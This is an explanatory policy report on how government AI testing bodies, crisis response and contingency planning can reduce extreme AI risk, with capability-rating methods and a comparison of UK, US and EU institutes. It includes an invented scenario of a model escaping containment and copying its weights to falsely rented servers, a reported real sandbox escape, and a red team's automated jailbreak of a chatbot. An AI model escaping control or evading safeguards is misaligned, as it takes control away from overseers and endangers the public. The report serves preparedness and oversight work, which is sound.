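# How Government AI Capacity, Crisis Response and Contingency Planning Reduce Extreme AI Risk

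## What the three policy routes are and how each could lower the risk

Extreme AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence contributes to harm on a global or civilisation-threatening scale. Governments can try to reduce it by changing what companies build, through licences, chip controls or treaties. They can also improve their own readiness by building technical expertise inside the state, preparing to respond when an AI system causes or threatens severe harm, and deciding in advance what to do if particular events occur. These three policy routes overlap, but they lower risk in different ways and can fail separately.

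Only very severe harms count as extreme. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses "catastrophe" only for events in which AI causes at least as much death, injury or property destruction as a major natural disaster. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) grades crisis scenarios as "systemic or national", "global catastrophic" or "existential", and extreme risk covers the top two grades. Smaller disasters still matter because a government would respond to them with much the same people and powers.

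### The main forms of extreme risk

One form of extreme AI risk is an attack by people who use AI as a tool. A general-purpose model could give a malicious group expert-level help with a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back. In a cyberattack, AI finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. An extreme cyberattack would do lasting damage to systems that keep people alive, such as power, hospitals and communications.

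Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Official definitions differ on how severe the outcome must be and how quickly it must unfold. Loss of control would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud servers or permission to move money. Some experts think the result could be as bad as human extinction. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem first.

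In a seizure of power, a person, company or government uses AI to gain control that no other institution can check. Mengesha and colleagues vary their power-concentration scenarios by whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor has authority to use the AI for that purpose, and whether a human approves the decisive step. The danger can therefore come from a lawful government, which complicates any plan to give governments more power over AI.

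### What each route contributes

Technical capacity is the staff, computing power, legal access and secure facilities that let a government understand and test AI systems itself. Without it, officials depend on what developers choose to tell them. Crisis response is what a government does, and can do at short notice, once an AI system is causing or about to cause severe harm. Contingency planning means deciding before an event what to do if it happens. It produces plans, draft laws and triggers. A trigger is a condition, set by officials in advance, that starts a planned action when it is met. Writing a response plan is part of contingency planning, while having the people and legal powers to carry it out is part of crisis response.

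Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) make nearly the same division in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They want the US government to have situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response, and they expect each to improve the others. For instance, knowing what new models can do helps officials write narrower rules, and officials can learn from an incident what they had failed to watch.

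An invented case makes the division of labour easier to see. It follows the method of *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which describes a plausible scenario for a threat, then examines how the government would detect it, what officials could do, and where the gaps are.

Suppose a company is using an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) for its own AI research. Months earlier, government testers tried the model in a mock data centre and found two ways it could escape the company's containment, but the company closed only one. On a Saturday night, the model uses the other to copy its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) onto servers rented from a cloud provider under a false name.

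An employee notices gaps in the logs and calls a hotline set up for such reports under the government's plan. The testers compare the logs with their earlier results and within hours judge the report credible. That judgement triggers the plan's response procedure, which names the lead agency and the official who can order cloud providers to suspend accounts. A response team sends the orders, asks two foreign governments to do the same, and keeps a hospital network running on backup while its data centre is offline. On Monday the testers are still searching for further copies. Over the following month the legislature considers a bill on companies' internal use of frontier models, which officials had drafted the year before.

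Without the testers, the duty officer has only the company's word, and the company has reasons to play the matter down. With testers but no response team or legal powers, officials understand what is happening but cannot stop it. With people and powers but no plan, they may spend Sunday arguing about who is in charge. The employee's warning is the step most likely to fail. In the loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, worried staff at the company could have warned the government but did not know whom to contact.

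The example favours the government, since a real model might finish copying itself before anyone looked at a log. But the premise is less remote than it was. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed what CNAS described as the first publicly known incident of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and gaining unauthorised internet access. Such an escape counts as loss of control in the strict sense only if people cannot regain control of the system, or can do so only at extreme cost.

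### From a government action to lower risk

For any of this to reduce extreme risk, a government action has to change at least one link in a chain: preventing the event, noticing it, containing it, recovering from it, or adopting better policy afterwards. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a framework that makes the links more precise. They trace harm through five stages:

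1. Development: someone builds an AI capability.
2. Diffusion: the capability becomes available to various users.
3. Use: someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, whether on purpose or by accident.
4. Initial harm: the first damaging event occurs.
5. Impact: further damage follows, such as deaths or economic loss.

Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails. Sending the emails is the use, getting into an arms manufacturer's files is the initial harm, and the impact comes when a hostile state buys the stolen designs.

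Measures that act on the first two stages change the technology or who can get it. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying. Measures that act later are adaptation, which reduces the damage from whatever AI is available. Of the adaptive measures, avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits what follows if it does. In the email example, hiding staff contact details is avoidance, training staff to spot fraud is defence, and planting false documents among the real ones is remedy.

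They give two main reasons for not relying on capability-modifying measures alone. The first is that safeguards fail, because people remove them, get round them or steal the model. The second is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later one company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that relied only on controlling developers would have to watch a growing number of increasingly small developers.

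The framework needs some adjustment for an AI system that escapes. In Bernardi and colleagues' own loss-of-control example, control is lost slowly, as institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. They note that some cases of lost control may have no "user" at all, and that in accidents, what counts as the initial harm is partly a matter of convention. For example, shutting down an escaped system's copies is remedy if the escape is the initial harm, but defence if the initial harm is the first damage the copies do. The table shows which links each route acts on.

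| Link | Stage or measure in Bernardi and colleagues | Technical capacity | Crisis response | Contingency planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing | Development and diffusion; avoidance | Tests that reveal dangerous abilities before release | Small effect, mainly by discouraging attackers who expect to fail | Triggers for restricting a model |
| Noticing | Information that later measures depend on | Staff who can tell a real warning from a false one | Hotlines and duty officers | Warning signs agreed in advance |
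| Containing | Defence or remedy | Advice on what would actually stop the system | Shutdown orders and isolation of networks | A named lead agency with settled authority |
| Recovering | Remedy | Checks that restored systems are clean | Restoring services and treating casualties | Stockpiles, backups and repair plans |
| Better policy afterwards | Back to development and diffusion | Evidence of what went wrong | Review of the incident | Draft laws ready to pass |

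Technical capacity appears in every row, but mostly as a support, because a test result prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Crisis response helps mainly in the middle of the chain. Contingency planning helps most at the end, because a shock can open a policy window, a short period in which laws that were politically impossible can pass. A government with no draft ready may miss the chance or pass a poor law.

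The effects of improvements at different links multiply. If, hypothetically, a dangerous event has a 10% chance of happening over some period and responders have a 50% chance of failing to contain it, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Cutting either probability by a fifth lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%, and cutting both by a fifth lowers it to 3.2%. The later links work differently, because recovery cannot help after an event that nobody survives, and better policy afterwards can only reduce the risk from the next event. The case for preparing post-crisis laws therefore depends on a smaller disaster coming before a much larger one, which may not happen.

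There is little evidence for the middle and end of the chain. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control, although there is extensive work on preventing that. Bengio and colleagues likewise found little concrete evidence that measures to build society's resilience work against AI harms. Most of their examples come from older problems such as epidemics, ordinary cyberattacks and storms.

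### Four criteria for comparing the routes

Tractability is how much progress a given amount of money, effort and political support is likely to produce. The best evidence is a record of what similar efforts achieved, such as testers hired, access to models secured or an order that reached a data centre in an exercise, along with how long they took and what they cost. A published strategy is weak evidence, since governments publish many that change nothing. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late.

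Robustness to political change means that the work would survive a new government or a minister with other priorities. Evidence of it includes what happened to budgets, staff and legal powers after past changes of leadership, whether rival parties support the work, and whether it has a basis in statute, which is usually harder to undo than an executive decision.

Side benefits are the value of the work if no AI catastrophe happens, minus any harm it does. A team that can test frontier models may also help a government buy AI sensibly, and a practised response team can deal with ordinary cyberattacks. These benefits count only if they show up in actual use. Mengesha and colleagues offer a related "no-regret" rule, which favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring. A capability is a specific thing a government can do in a crisis, such as ordering a data centre to stop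 running a model. But all their scenarios are crises, so a capability could rank high under that rule and still be useless in a decade without a crisis.

A programme's expected value here is the average reduction in extreme risk it produces, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The reduction is counterfactual, meaning it is measured against what would have happened without the programme. If a company would have fixed a flaw anyway, the government test that found it did little to reduce risk. Useful evidence would include near misses, exercises that compare prepared and unprepared teams, and results from fields such as pandemic planning, though none of these directly measures the effect on extreme AI risk.

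Winter and Bullock think the possible benefits exceed the costs by so much that precise estimates hardly matter. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting money and a 5% chance of improving a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution would justify its cost many times over. This is a reasonable argument for spending something, if one accepts that such a transition may be close. It helps much less in choosing between programmes, which all need scarce experts, because almost any plausible proposal passes the test.

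### Why people who disagree about AI support this work, and what they doubt

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists points of agreement between two groups. One thought AI would radically transform the world within about a decade, while the other expected gradual change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. Both said governments should build the technical expertise to track AI. Preparing for AI risks also appeals to people whose main concern is national strength. Egan and colleagues present risk management as a condition of American leadership in AI, citing the decades that nuclear power lost after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience a core part of a competitive national strategy.

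Winter and Bullock argue that supporters of a free market and supporters of strict regulation can both accept readiness as a first step, because it costs taxpayers money but places only a negligible burden on AI companies. However, the two groups agree mainly that the government should know more about AI. Someone who wants the government to employ good testers may still object to giving an official the power to switch off a data centre.

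Even people who accept the need to prepare often raise two doubts. The first is that a response would come too late. *AI 2027* predicts that control mechanisms other than alignment (training AI to act as people intend) will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a gradual loss of control as more likely than an instant one, which would leave time to act on early warnings. The second doubt is that the tools and emergency powers that let a government find and stop a rogue system could also help it watch its citizens or entrench itself.

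## Deciding which capabilities a government needs

A government preparing for an AI emergency has to choose which capabilities to build first. It can list possible disasters, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and prepare for those that rank highest. Or it can imagine many different disasters, work out what it would have to do in each, and build the capabilities that would help in the most cases or in the worst ones.

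Mengesha and colleagues call the first approach "predict-then-act". The second comes from decision making under deep uncertainty, a field that deals with problems where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Its practitioners look for plans that would work acceptably across many futures. They also agree on which conditions to monitor, and revise the plans when those conditions change. American defence planners, bank supervisors and Dutch flood planners have used versions of this approach.

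### Ranking risks, and why AI fits badly

The United Kingdom ranks its risks in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The department responsible for each risk describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. It gives the scenario a likelihood score from 1 to 5 and an impact score that covers deaths, economic damage, disrupted services and four other kinds of harm. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each step up the likelihood scale is about a fivefold increase in probability, and a score of 5 means a chance of at least 25%.

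The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released older official guidance that set two main conditions a risk had to meet before it was scored. The event had to be a credible possibility within two years, and officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would happen in the next year. An attack could qualify without evidence of that probability if there was credible evidence that someone intended to carry it out and was able to, and that the country was vulnerable.

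Neither the time horizon nor the likelihood floor is the main obstacle for AI. The two-year horizon now applies only to malicious acts, although Mengesha and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets a five-year horizon for accidents and other non-malicious risks. The likelihood floor is low, at 1 in 100,000, and some forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe far above it.

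A defensible estimate of likelihood is harder to produce. Officials put the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% because there had been three in the twentieth century, but there are no past cases of an escaped AI system causing mass deaths. The older guidance let officials leave out a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told a House of Lords committee that the UK was likely to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

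Officials also class AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, whereas the register covers "acute" events that need an emergency response. AI still enters the register indirectly, because the departments responsible for acute risks must show how chronic ones make them worse. The register can therefore cover a cyberattack that uses AI, but it has no obvious entry for an AI system that escapes by itself. When an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the technology department's separate AI risk register already did. Officials have therefore considered loss of control, but not in the register that the government uses to plan for its worst emergencies.

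A government can rank risks without assigning them probabilities. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) sort AI risks by urgency and potential consequences, without numerical thresholds. Where both are high, they recommend testing the system before deployment and keeping the option to shut it down. This avoids false precision, but an official would still have to work out who shuts the system down and with what powers.

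### How the influenza plans failed

Before COVID-19, Britain ranked the risk of a pandemic well, but its planning scenarios were flawed. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, British risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of COVID-19. In 2019 planners assumed 820,000 deaths in their worst case for pandemic influenza, but only 200 for any other new infectious disease. They had based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, and nobody planned for an unfamiliar disease on the scale of pandemic influenza. Planners also prepared to cope with mass illness rather than to stop the spread, so they gave too little thought to testing, contact tracing and isolation.

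An accurate ranking can therefore lead to the wrong preparations if officials plan for one scenario and never list the tasks that other versions of the disaster would require. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wanted planners to set out several scenarios for each risk. The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), says officials are reviewing the method, partly so that they can consider multiple scenarios, and will apply the lessons starting in 2027.

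British planning has always involved more than ranking risks. The government also keeps stockpiles and expert teams for consequences that many emergencies share. Tim Watson, a cyber security professor, supported both approaches in evidence for the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. He thought planners should list specific dangers, but warned that they often damage general resilience when they optimise for that list.

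### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues apply the second approach to AI. They start with four threat classes and fix three yes-or-no questions for each one.

| Threat class | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI been improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
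| Biological attack or accident | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? |
| Cyberattack or accident | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each. A complete library would hold 32 scenarios, but the paper's rating matrix has 28. When several scenarios fit one combination, the team kept the most severe and did not try to pick the most likely. Working through the combinations makes planners include cases they might otherwise skip, such as a biological accident at a laboratory with permission to use the AI and no intent to cause harm.

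The team then lists 65 capabilities, each pairing a function with a target. For example, "contain" plus "compute" might mean ordering a cloud provider to cut off a customer, and "contain" plus "deployment" might mean blocking access to a model already in public use. Four of the targets are parts of the AI supply chain, and the team added seven others that an emergency response might have to act on.

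Raters take each capability in each scenario and find the earliest moment at which three things are true: the scenario has created a need for it, a government acting in good faith would know and agree that it should act, and the action could reach its target. They then rate the capability with three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for the capability? If not, they leave the other ratings blank.
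- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time, with no specific preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it because no realistic substitute exists?
- Effectiveness (E): from 1, where the result is no different from doing nothing, to 3, where the capability changes the course of the crisis.
- Externalities (X): from 1, where the action costs only money and effort, to 3, where it does severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

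Each scenario also carries its severity grade (S): 1 for systemic or national, 2 for global catastrophic and 3 for existential.

A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. The "no-regret" count is the number of scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. For a capability c, counted over scenarios s:

no-regret(c) = |{s : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|

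The symbol ∧ means "and", and the outer bars mean "the number of". The "insurance" count is the number of scenarios, at least globally catastrophic, in which the response would fail without the capability and the capability is at least partly effective:

insurance(c) = |{s : N ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ S ≥ 2}|

The ratings below are invented to show how the two counts can disagree.

| Capability | Escaped model (S = 3) | Engineered pathogen (S = 2) | Attack on power grid (S = 1) | Seizure of power (S = 3) | No-regret count | Insurance count |
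|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise a lead agency | N no, E 2, X 1 | N yes, E 2, X 1 | N no, E 2, X 1 | N no, E 1, X 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cut off computing power | N yes, E 3, X 2 | Not applicable | N yes, E 2, X 3 | N yes, E 3, X 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Restore essential services | N no, E 1, X 1 | N no, E 2, X 1 | N yes, E 3, X 1 | Not applicable | 2 | 0 |

Cutting off computing power (the second row) helps in three scenarios, but in two of them it does severe harm, perhaps because hospitals lose their records along with everyone else. Only the escaped model counts under the no-regret test. The insurance rule sets no limit on harm, so the seizure of power counts as well, but the grid attack is excluded because it is not severe enough. Cutting off computing power ranks last under the no-regret test and first under the insurance rule.

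Without that limit, a government that followed the insurance rule alone could end up collecting its most dangerous powers. Mengesha and colleagues also try a "do-no-harm" rule, which admits only capabilities with an E of at least 2 and an X of 1, and a "decisive-only" rule, which requires an E of 3 and an X of at most 2. Deployability separates what a government can leave until the crisis from what it has to build beforehand, and is not part of any of these rules.

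### What the pilot found

The pilot covers only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Members of the research team did the rating, and nobody rated any capability more than twice. Mengesha and colleagues say they hold the specific ranking "lightly". The results are best read as a demonstration of the method, with some hints about what a proper study might find.

Two coordination capabilities, getting institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. If a larger study confirms this result, a government could start with coordination before its ministers agree on which AI risks are real. The first steps are also cheap: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking whether working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators already exist.

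The results were different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in only 4% of scenarios, or about one in the whole library, while containing AI systems already in use did so in 32%, the highest share. Coordination seems to help in almost every scenario but rarely to decide the outcome by itself. Naming a lead agency is a sound first choice, but a government that did nothing else would still have no way to halt a model.

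The raters also judged that a competent government could improvise much more in some crises than in others. They estimated the gap between the capabilities scenarios required and those officials could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. The difference is plausible, since most countries already have public health agencies and cyber response teams. It suggests that money set aside for AI emergencies should go first to threats that no existing agency handles.

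Four capabilities mattered only in existential scenarios: containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Preparing for these scenarios may therefore add only a few capabilities to those a government would already want for a global catastrophe. However, these four would be among the hardest to obtain and the easiest to abuse.

### If twelve capabilities all have to work

The raters judged up to 12 of the 13 capabilities necessary in some loss-of-control scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that one missing capability would make the response fail, and that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing".

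If a government needs all 12 capabilities, being fairly well prepared in each is not much use. Suppose each capability has a 90% chance of being ready when the crisis comes, independently of the others. The probability that all 12 are ready is then 0.9¹², or about 28%. For a 90% chance of having all 12, each would need about a 99.1% chance of being ready.

The same arithmetic affects how to spend money. Making one capability perfectly reliable while the other 11 stay at 90% raises the chance of having all 12 from 28% to 31%. If the other 11 are already perfectly reliable, the same improvement raises that chance from 90% to 100%. A funder who accepted this model would finish a short list of capabilities before starting a long one, and would be wary of paying for a single capability if nobody planned to complete the rest.

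Independence is a poor assumption, though, because one agency, budget or law may support several capabilities, which will then tend to be ready or unready together. If five governments in six are well organised, with each capability ready 98% of the time, and the sixth is badly organised, with each ready half the time, average readiness is still 90%. But the chance that a government picked at random has all 12 capabilities ready rises to about 65%. If all 12 were always ready or unready together, it would be 90%. Sharing resources can also lower the chance. If the same dozen experts are on the duty lists of four teams, calling up one team disables the other three, and the chance could fall below the 28% that independence implies.

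The all-or-nothing reading is also doubtful. The highest count in the pilot was 12, biological scenarios needed few capabilities, and one scenario, about winning a race to build highly capable AI, needed none of the 13. However, the raters have not yet covered 52 other capabilities, so the true counts could be higher.

A bigger problem is that the rating instructions are hard to reconcile with the claim that losing any one item makes all the others worthless. Raters judged each capability on the assumption that the earlier capabilities it relies on were missing and the later ones it feeds into were in place. To count towards the 12, a capability had to be at least partly effective under those conditions. A shutdown order, for example, would have to do some good without the monitoring that should have come before it.

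If each of the 12 capabilities independently has a 90% chance of being ready, and the response can still work with one missing, the chance of having enough is about 66%. If it can work with two missing, the chance is 89%. How many gaps are tolerable depends on the threat. Halving the spread of an engineered disease saves many people, but shutting down half the copies of a model that can copy itself may achieve little unless it gives responders time to find the rest. The pessimistic reading is therefore most plausible for a capable system that spreads quickly, and much less so for most other crises.

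### Earlier attempts at the same task

Two years before this pilot, Wasil and colleagues assessed gaps in the US government's readiness using three scenarios they chose. In the first, AI research speeds up until the developer loses control. In the second, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. This work touches three of Mengesha and colleagues' four threat classes, omitting only the concentration of power, though they describe it as covering just one.

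The older study is narrower but more detailed. Wasil and colleagues imagined the company's internal politics and how much officials knew, and arrived at ten recommendations specific enough for a minister to act on. For instance, they wanted governments to interview staff at AI companies regularly and to station inspectors inside those companies, as at nuclear plants. A yes-or-no grid is unlikely to produce ideas like these. But the study doesn't show which of the ten to do first, or whether they would help in a different kind of crisis. Planners could combine the two methods by using a grid to choose the scenarios and writing a detailed narrative for each.

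In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security published its Target Capabilities List, which federal planners had derived from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Deriving capabilities from scenarios was reasonable, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the choice of scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. The scenarios then stayed fixed, so the list continued to reflect them long after the threats had changed.

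Britain's nearest equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how ready the government is to respond to emergencies. The 2026 edition covered 23 response capabilities. The Cabinet Office reports that, for the first time, a dedicated team challenged the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the UK's only active means of preparing for sudden AI emergencies.

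Officials currently measure readiness against planning assumptions built on reasonable worst-case scenarios. If none of those scenarios describes an AI system out of control, officials can find 23 capabilities in good order without asking whether the government could locate and stop such a system. Adding a few AI scenarios is one of the easier proposals here to carry out, because it would be a modest change to an existing process. Someone would also need to take charge of it, because no department is responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government as a whole needs.

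### How the method can go wrong

The terrorism problem can also arise in a less obvious way. Because Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, the ranking depends on which scenarios are in the library. In the invented table above, restoring services has a higher no-regret count than cutting off computing power (2 to 1). If two more escaped-model scenarios with the same ratings were added, cutting off computing power would lead by 3 to 2, even though no one had changed their mind about any capability or probability. Planners who don't estimate likelihoods are in effect treating every scenario as equally important, and they should be ready to defend that.

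A fixed grid reduces this danger but cannot remove it, because someone still chooses the classes and the questions. Mengesha and colleagues compared their library with five possible worlds that British government scientists had described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of them, but only 14% fitted "Slow Burn", and the library suited "Take-off" better. Keeping the more severe scenario in each cell also skews the library towards "Take-off". Someone who expects slow progress in AI could fairly object that the priorities are robust only across futures where AI advances quickly.

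Outdated scenarios are a bigger problem for AI than they were for terrorism, because models' capabilities can change within a year. The team recommends revisiting the library and ratings whenever agreed warning signs appear. That is good advice, but the American scenarios show how easily officials can fail to update a finished list.

No government has ever had to recover an escaped frontier model, so any rating of how well one would do is an informed guess. Raters can at least write down their reasons before they choose a number, as the team did, so that others can see where they disagree. More raters would help, but the full matrix has 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, each with up to five ratings, and few people are qualified to judge them. The team tried using language models as raters and thinks planners should check such ratings against expert judgement before relying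 on them.

Raters are told to assume that the government is acting in good faith, which makes sense for a pandemic but not for a scenario where the government itself is seizing power. For such scenarios, a useful list of capabilities would have to include things that courts, legislatures and regional governments can do without the executive's help.

Even a good list only ranks capabilities by priority, without a budget or timetable. A capability that would help in 20 scenarios but takes eight years and a new statute may be a worse one to build first than one that helps in 12 and needs only a telephone rota. The ratings also describe what a generically competent government would need, so each country has to check what it already has. Qiao and colleagues attempted a rough check of this kind across 24 countries, using public information up to August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in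 institutions and organisation. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and the countries were also weak in technical safety and evaluation.

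## Building a public body that can test AI systems

Most capabilities a government might want in an AI emergency depend on people who can judge what a particular system can do. Qiao and colleagues' check of 24 countries found that technical evaluation was one of the weak areas. Many governments now have public bodies for this work. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to Britain's, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The terms on which such bodies operate can differ widely, as the British, American and European ones show.

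The UK set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 to test frontier models with their developers' consent. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, so it can require cooperation that the other two bodies have to request.

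### From getting the model to publishing the result

Testers need access to a model before its release, because attackers get it when the public does. They also need a copy with the safeguards off to learn what someone who stole the model could do with it, since the public version may refuse to write attack code that it is able to write. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, these agreements let developers hand over models with reduced safeguards or none.

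Once testers have the model, they examine what it can do and how hard it is to get past its safeguards. They measure its abilities by setting it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network. To test the safeguards, a "red team" plays the attacker. The New York Times describes four UK AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it produced a recipe.

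A government needs intelligence and incident reports to learn whether anybody is trying to use a model for harm, because tests cannot show this. Much of that information is classified. UK AISI recruits some staff from the intelligence agencies, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, also reviewed the design of UK AISI's hardest simulated network.

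Test results go to developers, who can fix the model, and to ministers, who can change policy or warn the public. In Britain, the route to ministers is short. Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser when the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her further role as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

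Publication is the last step, and it covers only some of the work. It lets outside researchers check the methods and helps governments that have no testers. But a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would also help attackers, and UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

The needs differ from step to step:

| Step | People and pay | Computing power | Security clearance | Legal access |
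|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Lawyers and negotiators on ordinary public pay | Little | For staff who handle unreleased models | An agreement with the developer or a right in law |
| Testing | AI engineers, hackers, biologists and chemists, on pay that can compete with industry | Enough for thousands of attempts, and to host models whose weights are public | For the most dangerous biological and cyber work | Permission to remove safeguards and attack the model |
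| Adding threat intelligence | A few analysts who understand both AI and the threat | Secure machines, isolated from the internet | High, for everyone involved | Sharing agreements with intelligence agencies |
| Advising | Senior staff whom ministers and developers trust | None | For classified briefings | Terms that let testers tell ministers what they found |
| Publishing | Researchers who can write for outsiders | None | For whoever decides what stays secret | A right to publish without the developer's approval |

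Pay is the hardest of these for most governments. UK AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), which is high for a civil servant, but many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The institute therefore relies on people who want to do the work for its own sake, at least for a few years.

Computing power can be inexpensive. One attempt on UK AISI's hardest network typically cost $168 in model usage, whereas designing, building and securing the network took five months. Computing power matters more when a government has to run open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines, or does its own safety research.

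### The British, American and European bodies compared

The AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. That budget predates October 2026, when HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million without saying over what period (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread evenly over three years, the new money would raise the annual budget to £106 million.

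CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. At UK AISI's top salary, that budget would pay about 50 people and leave nothing for computing, contractors or offices.

The EU's AI Office has more staff than either, but most of them work outside its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that a Commission vice-president told the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in that unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

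| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million), before the October 2026 increase | $10 million | Unclear from public sources |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Unclear from public sources | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, under agreements with developers | Compulsory on request since 2 August 2026 |
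| Power over developers | None | None of its own | Can demand information, require corrective measures and apply sanctions |

From August 2025, developers of the most advanced AI models had to notify the European Commission about them and to assess and reduce the models' risks, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce those duties for another year. The Commission describes that year as one of technical talks with developers. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can now obtain models for evaluation and require developers to correct problems.

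A legal right to access a model is of little use without people who can test it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* concludes that the office has far fewer resources than its mandate needs. It cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times the size of the current safety unit. Hiring has also been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that when the office had about 125 staff, it had not yet appointed a head of the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

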